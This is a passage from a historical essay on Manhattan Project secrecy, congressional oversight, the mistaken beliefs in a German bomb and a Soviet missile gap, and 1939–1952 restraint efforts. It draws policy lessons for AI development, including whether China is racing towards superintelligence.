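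Truman may not have fully understood the plan even in July. On 25 July, the day the Army received the order to attack, he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that the attack would be aimed at soldiers and sailors, not women and children. But the order listed four cities. Most historians have not taken the journal entry at face value, but Wellerstein thinks Truman believed what he wrote. If so, the president had the legal power to change the order but did not accurately understand what it meant.

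Truman used that power two weeks later. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready. Marshall wrote on the report that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Wellerstein's evidence for this is the diary of Wallace, who was by then Secretary of Commerce. The episode shows that the president could order a stop, at least to the use of the bomb, and that Truman did so once he could see what the weapon had done.

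### Compartmentalisation and the spies

Congress's ignorance followed from compartmentalisation, the general rule that each participant learned only what their own task required. Army regulations required managers to divide employees into small teams that did not discuss or inspect each other's work. Engineers split up blueprints so that no one person could work out the purpose of a plant. Operators in the electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false account of what they were making. Groves applied the rule to officials and legislators too, and said that nobody should have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position".

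The scientists complained more about compartmentalisation than about any other part of the security system. The physicist Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos after a month, partly because of it. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed by eighteen months the discovery that uranium-235 could be made in bomb quantities. That figure is his own estimate. The shelving of the MAUD report in 1941 supports his complaint, but it happened before the Army took over. Groves maintained that his rule improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting".

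Security officers found no evidence of German or Japanese spying on the project, but Soviet agents obtained information from several of its laboratories. In 1943 investigators found that employees of the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco through members of the American Communist Party. In 1944 the FBI discovered that another agent had collected technical material from the Chicago laboratory. Investigators broke up both groups but did not find the most damaging spies, who were at Los Alamos, until after the war. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed documents on the implosion bomb.

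Compartmentalisation limited people to the secrets they needed for their work. It therefore did not stop Fuchs, a physicist whose work gave him access to a great deal, but it did shut out senators, whose job was to judge the project as a whole. Haste weakened security further. In July 1943 Groves cleared Oppenheimer, whom an Army investigator suspected of continuing Communist ties, because he thought Oppenheimer was indispensable. Groves seems to have judged Oppenheimer correctly, but he also said that the speed of the work came first in every such decision.

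The Soviet government knew about the bomb long before most American leaders did. One of its British agents, John Cairncross, supplied a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, the month before Bush took the findings to Roosevelt. Stalin had known about the bomb for years when Truman, who had learned of it three months earlier, told him at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

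### Would secrecy buy time for AI safety?

Ord applies this to plans to build powerful AI first and work out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence. He argues that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak its main ideas within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time for safety. He concludes that research on safety and control has to happen alongside AI development.

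The spying record supports the first step, that ideas leak, more than the second, that rivals will then be close behind. By October 1945 the Soviet Union had a very detailed description of the implosion bomb, but it did not test its own bomb until 1949. Historians often estimate that spying saved it one or two years. Britain is an even better test, because its scientists had learned directly by working at Los Alamos. It tested its first bomb in 1952, seven years after the Americans, though it also started late and had less to spend. By Ord's own distinction between insight and grind, spies could pass on the insight, but both countries still had to do the grind of finding uranium and building reactors and factories.

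How much this helps an AI developer depends on what a thief takes. A rival who steals a research idea still needs chips, data and engineers, so the leader might keep a useful advantage, as the United States did. The theft of a finished model is much worse, because the rival also gets the result of all the computing used to train it. Nobody could copy Hanford's plutonium that way. Ord's estimate of the lead is therefore too pessimistic for some leaks and perhaps too optimistic for others.

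Ord's practical conclusion holds despite this objection, because a developer cannot know in advance which kind of leak will happen, or notice every leak when it does. American investigators learned about the losses at Los Alamos only after the war, so they could not have known in 1945 how far ahead the country was. Ord also acknowledges that Soviet success may have depended on unusual conditions, particularly the many Western sympathisers who spied out of conviction, but he suspects that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers in the same way.

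Secrecy can also give information away. Soviet physicists guessed that an American bomb project existed when well-known names disappeared from scientific journals. In August 1945 Groves released an official account of the project, and its first printing included a sentence on reactor poisoning, the effect that had shut down the first Hanford reactor. His staff cut the sentence from the next version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the deletion that the subject was important.

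Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz discusses alongside Ord's, object to secrecy for a different reason. They argue that it harms deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation needs, whether or not the secrets leak. The Manhattan Project supports their point about deliberation, most clearly in how it treated its own scientists.

### The scientists' attempts to be heard

Scientists who disapproved of the project could leave, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did in late 1944, but they had no recognised way to argue about policy until the following spring. On 2 May 1945 Stimson asked Truman to appoint a group to advise on the use of the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. He called it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to create a permanent body. Four physicists who held leading positions in the project, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton,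 served as its scientific panel. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Some of the Chicago scientists disagreed. Seven of them, including Szilard, wrote a report dated 11 June as a committee chaired by James Franck, a German-born physicist. The Franck Report argued that other countries would have their own bombs within a few years, so American safety would depend on an international agreement. It also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for such an agreement. Franck and his colleagues proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many nations.

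Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson, and it is unclear whether Stimson ever read it. The idea of a demonstration did reach the scientific panel, whose four physicists considered several versions and reported on 16 June that they could propose none likely to end the war. They may well have been right, but they were answering a narrower question, whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The Franck Report's main argument, about what would happen between the United States and the Soviet Union afterwards, received no proper reply.

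Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. In a petition of 17 July, he and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the full terms, and to weigh the danger of an arms race before deciding. Truman never saw it. The petition went from Compton to the Army, and Groves did not send it on to Stimson's office until 1 August, a week after the order to attack, which Groves had drafted. Ord writes that the petition failed because it went through James Byrnes, who opposed it, but Ord seems to have confused it with an appeal that Szilard made to Byrnes in person that May.

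Delay only partly explains why these efforts changed so little. Papers Past's *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a newspaper account based on long-secret files, describes officials as unwilling to consider any course that might prolong the war. The scientists were also divided, and the best-known of them, who sat on the panel, had endorsed military use. Reaching Truman sooner would have given him a better statement of the risks, but probably would not have changed his decision.

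The hidden budget may also have put pressure on officials. Szilard, who was not a neutral witness, recalled Byrnes telling him in May that the project had cost two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. The remark suggests that officials who had spent so much without a public vote felt they needed a result to justify the spending, though it does not show that cost decided anything.

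Ord thinks it was a large mistake to exclude the scientists in 1941, and that the government should have commissioned written advice from them, which it would not have had to follow. This would have had very little downside. The advice would probably have been most useful in 1943 or 1944, when officials had not yet chosen a target and had given little thought to the world after the war.

### The law of 1946

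The scientists had much more success once the secret was out. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed serving officers to hold the leading posts in a new atomic agency and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of security. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, who could now speak to legislators and reporters without going through Groves, went to Washington and helped to defeat the bill. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut sponsored the alternative that became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

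The Act gave the programme to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. On 1 January 1947 the commission took over the Army's plants and laboratories. It owned nearly all the country's fissionable material. A committee of scientists advised it, and another committee represented the armed forces. But the Act made much of the wartime secrecy permanent. Information about the design of weapons or the production of fissionable material was secret from its creation until the commission declassified it.

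Even when Congress passed this law, it did not know about the Quebec Agreement with Britain. The law's limits on sharing information ended most atomic cooperation between the two countries. The executive branch disclosed the agreement to the new congressional committee only in 1947.

Congress created that committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, in response to how little it had known during the war. The committee had nine members from each house, and the Act obliged the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". All bills on atomic energy went to it, so the commission could not play one committee off against another. Its members served for long periods and had their own staff with access to secret material. Elmer Thomas and his colleagues had none of this in June 1944, when they had to judge the bomb from a single meeting. The Joint Committee also used its powers, holding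 long hearings in 1949 on a charge by one of its own senators that the commission was guilty of "incredible mismanagement".

Critics accused the committee of becoming an advocate for the programme it supervised. Its members built their careers on atomic energy, and they were more likely to criticise the commission for doing too little than for doing too much. The clearest early example is a 1949 letter from the chairman, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, written when Truman had to decide whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. In it McMahon argued against those who opposed a "crash" effort, and he called it easily the longest letter he had ever written to Truman. McMahon was well informed and sincerely alarmed, and a legislator may support a weapon without neglecting his duty. But other members of Congress relied on the committee for independent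 judgement, and secrecy left them few other sources. Congress split up the commission in 1974, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

By the time the Joint Committee began work, the United States had the plants, the contractors, the trained staff and a small stock of bombs. The committee's members could find out far more than Engel had, but it was too late for them to decide whether to build any of this, and closing it down would have meant giving up a weapon that military planners had begun to count on. Overseers who start work after a programme is built can still change who runs it and how openly. Their best chance to change its direction is at the next large commitment, which for the Joint Committee was the hydrogen bomb. To do so, they need the power to refuse funding and enough independence from the programme to be willing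 to use that power. The 1946 Act gave Congress the information it had lacked during the war, but it could not guarantee that independence.

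## The German bomb and the missile gap: two mistaken beliefs about a rival

The Manhattan Project's leaders justified its haste and secrecy by the danger that Germany would build the bomb first. But by mid-1942 the German government had decided against a full-scale effort, about six months before Roosevelt approved the factories that became Oak Ridge and Hanford. In the late 1950s, American analysts similarly overestimated the Soviet missile force. Both cases bear on AI because the usual argument for hurrying, and for postponing outside control, is that China will build advanced AI first.

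### Why the émigrés expected a German bomb

German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany had the physicists and the industry to exploit it. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* dates the start of the German programme to April 1939, months before Einstein's warning reached Roosevelt. In April the chemist Paul Harteck told the German War Office that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage", and the government banned uranium exports. In 1940 German armies captured a large supply of uranium in Belgium and the world's biggest heavy-water plant in Norway. By October of that year Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, was running reactor experiments in Berlin comparable to Fermi's in New York.

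Refugees from Hitler had particular reason to take this seriously. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum that started the British programme. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) quotes their reasoning. They thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because wind would spread the radioactivity and kill many civilians. But they also thought that Germany might be developing it and that no shelter would protect people against it, so the best reply was "a counter-threat with a similar weapon". This was an argument for having the bomb as a deterrent, which would not require dropping it.

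Joseph Rotblat reached the same position independently. A Polish physicist who had come to Liverpool for a year, he saw in early 1939 that a bomb might be possible and spent months wondering whether he could justify working on one. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he describes taking his calculations to his old professor in Poland in August 1939. The professor found no mistake in them and told him that the choice was up to his own conscience, but said that he himself would not do such work. Rotblat returned to England just before the war began, and Germany's rapid conquest of Poland convinced him that working on a bomb was justified.

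American fears peaked in mid-1942. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping fission bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and assumed that German physicists were as able as his own and had started earlier. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but also convenient, since Compton wanted the American programme to go faster.

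### What Germany decided in 1942

Compton was right about what the German physicists knew. They had identified both routes to a bomb, uranium-235 and plutonium, but they judged the work harder and riskier than the Americans did.

The German effort was also poorly organised. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a comparison of early reactor experiments in six countries, describes two rival German programmes at the outbreak of war, one under the Ministry of Education and one under the Army. The Army soon took over the ministry's uranium, but its effort then split between Heisenberg's group and another under Kurt Diebner, an Army physicist. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite, which Fermi later used in his reactor, absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. That left the Germans dependent on heavy water, which was already scarce before Norwegian saboteurs and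 Allied bombers reduced the supply further.

On 5 December 1941, with the German advance stuck outside Moscow, the German Army's head of research wrote to the institutes that uranium work had to be certain of yielding an application in the foreseeable future. Eleven days later, at a conference, the Army decided to cut its funding sharply and hand control back to the civilian research council. In June 1942 Heisenberg and his colleagues told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was possible in principle but unrealistic in the time available. Heisenberg asked for modest funds for a reactor, and got them. According to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, this meeting only confirmed the low priority that the Army had already given the project, though accounts often treat it as the turning point.

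Historians still argue over whether Heisenberg and others held back on purpose. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, rejects the idea that sabotage, incompetence or moral scruple explains why Germany built no bomb. In his account, Heisenberg concluded by 1941 that a bomb would take many years and exceed Germany's means in wartime, and was relieved not to have to choose between building one for Hitler and risking his life by refusing. Gottstein worked under Heisenberg after the war and writes in his defence, so I would treat his account of Heisenberg's feelings with some caution. But the government dropped the idea of a wartime bomb, whatever its physicists privately hoped.

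German experts also misjudged their rival, thinking that the Allies probably could not build a bomb either. Heisenberg, then a prisoner in England, did not at first believe the news of Hiroshima. Each side had wrongly assumed that the other would draw the same conclusions as it did from the same physics, which led the Americans to hurry and the Germans to relax.

### What the Allies found out, and when

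By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was making no real progress towards a bomb. It had a spy in Germany, Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. It could also follow Heisenberg's movements easily, which suggested that he was not running a secret crash programme, and it saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. British officials passed this evidence and their conclusion to the Manhattan Project.

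In January 1944 Groves replied that the British evidence was "indirect and negative", and that he could not accept it as final while reports of German uranium stocks and the early interest of German scientists remained unexplained. This was reasonable, since failing to see a bomb project does not prove that none exists. But hardly any intelligence could have met his standard before Germany's defeat. Wellerstein observes that a German bomb was so unacceptable that the mere possibility of one could justify nearly anything.

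Other leaders changed their language earlier. When Stimson briefed congressional leaders in February 1944, he told them that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". At the June briefing, he spoke of the race in the past tense and said Germany had probably been ahead at the beginning. By then, the fear of Germany had become a justification for money the project had already spent.

The proof came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe to look for German weapons research. Boris Pash, an Army security officer, commanded it. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, had not worked on the Manhattan Project, so he could not betray its secrets if the Germans caught him. The team questioned scientists, searched laboratories and tested river water for the radioactivity that large reactors would have left. In late November 1944, in newly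 captured Strasbourg, it found the papers of German nuclear physicists, which showed that their work was still at the research stage. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* reproduces a later recollection in which Goudsmit called this evidence irrefutable and noted that he had it eight months before the first American test.

Goudsmit was less certain at the time and wanted further investigations to confirm the finding. Groves kept his doubts until the following spring. In April 1945 the mission seized most of Germany's uranium and found Heisenberg's last reactor in a cellar in Haigerloch. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which Fermi had achieved in December 1942. Reed counts about twenty experimental reactor assemblies in wartime Germany, compared with about sixty in the United States. The German programme never moved from research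 to production.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Strasbourg. By then it had spent about two-thirds of its total through 1945, and the Hanford reactors were just beginning to produce plutonium. Its purpose had also gradually changed, without anyone formally deciding on it, from deterring Hitler to using the bomb against a country that did not have one. The Military Policy Committee had been discussing a Japanese target since the spring of 1943, and that June Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would change if they had Japan in mind rather than Germany.

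### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Rotblat joined Los Alamos in early 1944. In March, over dinner at the house of James Chadwick, head of the British scientists there, he heard Groves remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Rotblat recalls his shock, because Soviet soldiers were then dying in their thousands fighting Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the arms race Bohr expected between East and West. Meanwhile Rotblat could see how much money and labour the Americans needed, and he doubted that Germany could manage the same while losing the war.

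According to the 1989 interview, Chadwick gave Rotblat the last piece of evidence in October 1944, when he told him that intelligence showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. The historian who interviewed Rotblat was surprised that this came a month before Strasbourg, but the date fits what Wellerstein found about the British assessment. Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick file and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. He showed that much of the file was invented, and they let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

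Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason, although fear of Germany had brought many of the others in. He later set out the explanations his colleagues gave him for staying. Most often, they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide what happened to their work. That judgement is harsh, and he made it forty years later from conversations, some of which took place long after the war. Security officers had forbidden him a fuller discussion at the time.

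Timing also mattered, because scientists who had only just learned that the plutonium gun would not work were absorbed in making implosion succeed, and the next goal was always a few months away. A group of them did object in the summer of 1945, in Szilard's petition among other places, but by then they objected to using the bomb, not to building it.

Tallarita read Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to find out why people at AI companies keep building something they think might destroy civilisation. One explanation is that discovery seems inevitable. Oppenheimer said of the deep things in science that "they are found because it was possible to find them". Chadwick decided in the spring of 1941 that some country would build the bomb sooner or later, began taking sleeping pills, and two years later went to lead the British team. Another is the fear, held by Frisch and Peierls, that the enemy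 will build it. Tallarita also mentions national prestige, which makes governments want whatever weapon their rivals have, and the difficulty of believing that a catastrophe will really happen. On that last point, Tallarita admits to having taken the risk from superintelligence seriously since 2015 without changing any important life choice because of it.

Tallarita concludes that superintelligence, if it is feasible, will very probably be built for some of the same reasons. The history supports a narrower claim. The belief that Germany would build the bomb started the work, but it cannot explain why people continued after November 1944, when Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one. Curiosity, momentum and a new target were enough to keep them going. Inevitability is also a weak reason for haste, because someone who believes a technology will come eventually can still prefer it to come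 later. AI researchers who say that only the Chinese threat justifies the pace should therefore be able to say what they would do if the threat turned out to be much smaller, as one physicist could in 1944.

### The missile gap

On 21 August 1957 the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American test missiles were still failing. On 7 November a committee of outside experts under the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither warned President Dwight Eisenhower in a secret report that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. The committee urged him to build many more missiles and a national system of fallout shelters.

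The fear was that a few hundred Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers before they took off. The United States would then have little left to retaliate with, and the Soviet government might attack or threaten to. Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalled secret estimates from 1958 in which the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs perhaps as early as 1959, almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks that summer. Neither he nor the other youngest member of his department joined RAND's generous pension scheme, because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

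Analysts in the Army and the Navy thought the figures were too high, but the Air Force view prevailed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged that view by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and it is still unclear how far he believed in it.

American spy satellites began to return photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960. As analysts studied them, estimates of the Soviet missile force fell sharply. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies put it at 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg remembered the true figure as four missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. By either count, the gap had been in America's favour. Khrushchev had been bluffing, and had passed up the crash programme that might have given him a disabling first strike.

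In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced the American lead in a speech. The correct count had removed the original reason for the American build-up, much as the evidence found at Strasbourg had for the Manhattan Project, but both programmes continued. By 1967 the United States had a thousand Minuteman missiles as well as other types, and the Soviet Union, which had started its own large expansion in the mid-1960s, was catching up.

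### Belfield's argument

In 2022, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, used both episodes to warn people who work on AI. His argument has five steps.

1. Able and well-meaning experts believed that they were in a race with a totalitarian enemy for a decisive weapon.
2. They were wrong, because Germany decided against a full-scale effort in 1942 and the Soviet Union decided against a large missile force in 1958.
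3. The United States would not have sprinted when it did if these experts had not called for it and then done the work.
4. The sprints therefore brought dangerous weapons forward, perhaps by a decade for the bomb and five years for the missiles, and helped to start the real arms races that followed.
5. People who worry about AI could make the same mistake about a Chinese drive for AGI, so they should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own.

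The third step is well supported for the bomb. Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum because they feared Germany, the memorandum led to the MAUD report, and Roosevelt's decision of October 1941 followed that report. The step is weaker for the missiles, because the Air Force had its own reasons to want them and, after Sputnik, the public demanded a response that no group of analysts could have prevented.

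The dates in the fourth step are guesses, because nobody knows when an American government at peace would have paid for Oak Ridge. But there is good evidence that the American bomb sped up the Soviet one. Stalin had kept a small atomic laboratory going since 1943, and he ordered a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

Belfield's critics can fairly reply that the belief was reasonable when people formed it. Germany had a head start, first-rate physicists and captured uranium, and until 1942 Germany and the United States were in similar positions. The Department of Energy stresses that nobody could have been sure of the outcome in the early years. Critics can also reply that if Germany alone built the bomb, the result might be Nazi victory, while a needless American programme would cost a small fraction of the war budget. Even a one-in-ten chance of a German bomb would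 therefore have justified the expense. Belfield accepts much of this and grants that the scientists were arguably right to begin.

This reply can justify the decision to start the Manhattan Project, but it gets weaker with each year after that. The Americans had almost no intelligence about the German bomb effort in 1942, but by 1944 they had a good deal, and all of it suggested that Germany was not close to a weapon. If any remaining chance of disaster justifies the next step, there is never a reason to stop, as Groves's answer to the British showed. The analysts' mistake is harder to excuse in the missile case, because there was dissent inside the government from the start.

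The other reply is that the United States would have had a nuclear rival even without Hitler, because the Soviet Union built a bomb in 1949. Spies and the American example sped up that work, but Soviet physicists understood fission and would eventually have built a bomb anyway. A United States that had waited might have faced Stalin with no bomb of its own. The date surprised American experts, who had expected the Soviet bomb years later. Intelligence can therefore underestimate a rival as well as overestimate one, and Belfield's selection of cases does not show how often governments see races that do not exist. He concedes this and mentions the battleship race before 1914 as one that was probably real.

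Only a modest version of the argument holds up. Governments wrongly believe they are in a race often enough, and the mistake does enough harm, that they should spend heavily on finding out whether the race is real and decide beforehand what evidence would make them change course.

### Is China racing?

At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by some months. This differs from both historical cases. Germany never had a working reactor, and the Soviet missile force of 1961 was a small fraction of the American one, whereas Chinese companies can clearly build advanced AI. Belfield asks a separate question, whether the Chinese state is making an all-out effort to reach AGI or superintelligence first. A company can stay a few months behind by learning from published methods and rivals' products, and would do so for ordinary commercial reasons.

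Some Chinese executives do say that this is their goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that he was aiming for AGI. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology group Alibaba, called superintelligence the ultimate aim in September 2025. The government declared in 2017 that China should lead the world in AI by 2030. These statements are some evidence of intent, but a rival may exaggerate, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, and chief executives everywhere have investors and recruits to impress.

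Official policy puts more emphasis on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, aims mainly to put AI into factories, hospitals, research and public services, with a target of 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest would probably not centre its plan on adoption. Chinese companies have also made many of their best models free to download. That is hard to reconcile with a secret drive for a decisive lead, although a company that is behind may give its models away to win users.

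China's publicly known spending on AI falls well short of a national sprint. In February 2025 Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud computing and AI over three years, and later said it would exceed that. The original pledge is about $18 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of Chinese output, while the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American output in its peak year. Alibaba is only one company, so China's total spending could be higher. A national AI fund announced a month earlier was much smaller, at about 60 billion yuan. Stargate's target is far larger than the two combined.

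American export controls make the evidence harder to interpret. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the embargo on chips was. Low spending by Chinese companies might therefore reflect what they can buy more than what they want to buy. The smuggling that Horowitz and Kahn describe is also ambiguous, since a state in a hurry and a company with impatient customers would both pay for banned chips. The controls also give the Chinese government a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and American officials may then take that effort as proof that China was racing all along.

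On this evidence, China has a serious commercial AI industry trying to catch up and a government that wants the economic benefits. The evidence that China has a state crash programme aimed at superintelligence is weak. The possibility is still not negligible, because a government can change its mind within months, and an American national project announced as a race against China would give it good reason to do so.

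### What intelligence would settle it

The Alsos scientists could look for physical evidence, such as uranium, heavy water, large factories and radioactivity in rivers. The satellites of 1960 photographed launch sites. Satellites can now photograph a large data centre, its cooling equipment and its power supply, and analysts can estimate from these how many chips it holds. But a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains a new model, so imagery can indicate China's computing capacity without showing how China is using it.

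Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, changes in government budgets, and where computing power is concentrated, and also spying on officials. Together, some findings would be hard to explain as ordinary business. The state might order rival companies to pool their chips, or give one laboratory first claim on electricity and imported hardware, as Groves had on copper and steel. Very large data centres might run at full power with no paying customers, while companies that used to publish their best models stopped. If these signs stayed absent while Chinese companies kept competing with each other and selling what they built, observers should become more confident that there was no sprint, as the British did in 1943.

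Such signs would still not reveal a small group that had found a way to do much more with fewer chips. In 1944 the United States sent an agent, Moe Berg, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich, partly out of a similar worry that the Germans had stumbled on an easier way to make a bomb. Detecting that kind of surprise requires sources inside the laboratories or an agreement that lets each side check the other.

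Someone also has to act on such an assessment. The British assessment of 1943 went to Groves, who had every reason to continue, and members of Congress were told about a race that their own informants were starting to doubt. An assessment of China would have the same weakness if only the agencies and companies that favour speed could read it. The legislators who approve the funding would need to see it, along with any dissents, and to see an updated version whenever the evidence changes.

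## Three attempts to hold back nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1952

A government that cannot find out what a rival is doing can still try to agree with it to hold back. Physicists and officials tried three times between 1939 and 1952 to hold back nuclear weapons. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing on fission. In 1946 the American government proposed international ownership of the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Between 1949 and 1952 some of its advisers tried to prevent the hydrogen bomb, or at least to postpone its first test. Only Szilard's attempt partly succeeded, a year later than he wanted.

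### Szilard asks physicists to keep quiet

Szilard had worried about secrecy for years before anyone discovered fission. In 1934 he patented the idea of a chain reaction, and he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he told a professor in England that physicists in the field might need something like a conspiracy, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history that draws on Szilard's papers. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

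Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible if each splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, but nobody had yet measured whether it did. Szilard wanted physicists to keep any such measurement to themselves. When he approached Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both of them had wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

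On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might make bombs possible, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

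By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought publication was a basic duty of science, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers. When he saw the French article, he concluded there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself.

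He and his friends tried to organise a general agreement. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled the proposal to one of Joliot's collaborators. Physicists would go on sending papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile the manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also seen neutrons coming from uranium, agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

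Joliot refused. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, and they were right about the only kind physicists then imagined, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. They were more interested in nuclear power, and they needed to publish first to raise money for it. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

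An American science news service made things worse by mistakenly reporting that the Carnegie group had already made the French discovery. The group had found only a harmless side effect of fission. The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard explained the mistake the next day, but Joliot cabled back that he would publish. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that Groves released in 1945, attributes the refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart's evidence suggests that the French had too many other reasons for the letter to have been decisive.

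On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and one of them warned the British government. In Germany, the article prompted two letters to the authorities, including the one in which Paul Harteck promised an unsurpassable advantage. Ord notes that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the article appeared.

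Szilard had come close to agreement, but one refusal defeated him because anyone can read a published number. The French also had no way to check whether the others would keep their word. Even a perfect agreement might have caused little delay. Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another once they knew of fission, and a German laboratory could have measured the neutrons for itself.

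### Censorship in 1940 and its effect on Germany

The outbreak of war in September 1939 stopped French, British and German scientists from publishing on fission, but American journals continued to print such work. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act, and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists whose careers would suffer if they did not publish. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of the committee's rare meetings told the physicists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

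Szilard had already begun by holding back a long paper of his own, which concluded that a reactor would probably work. The most important result he helped to suppress was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it. But George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia who had let the 1939 papers go ahead, had changed his mind and asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret.

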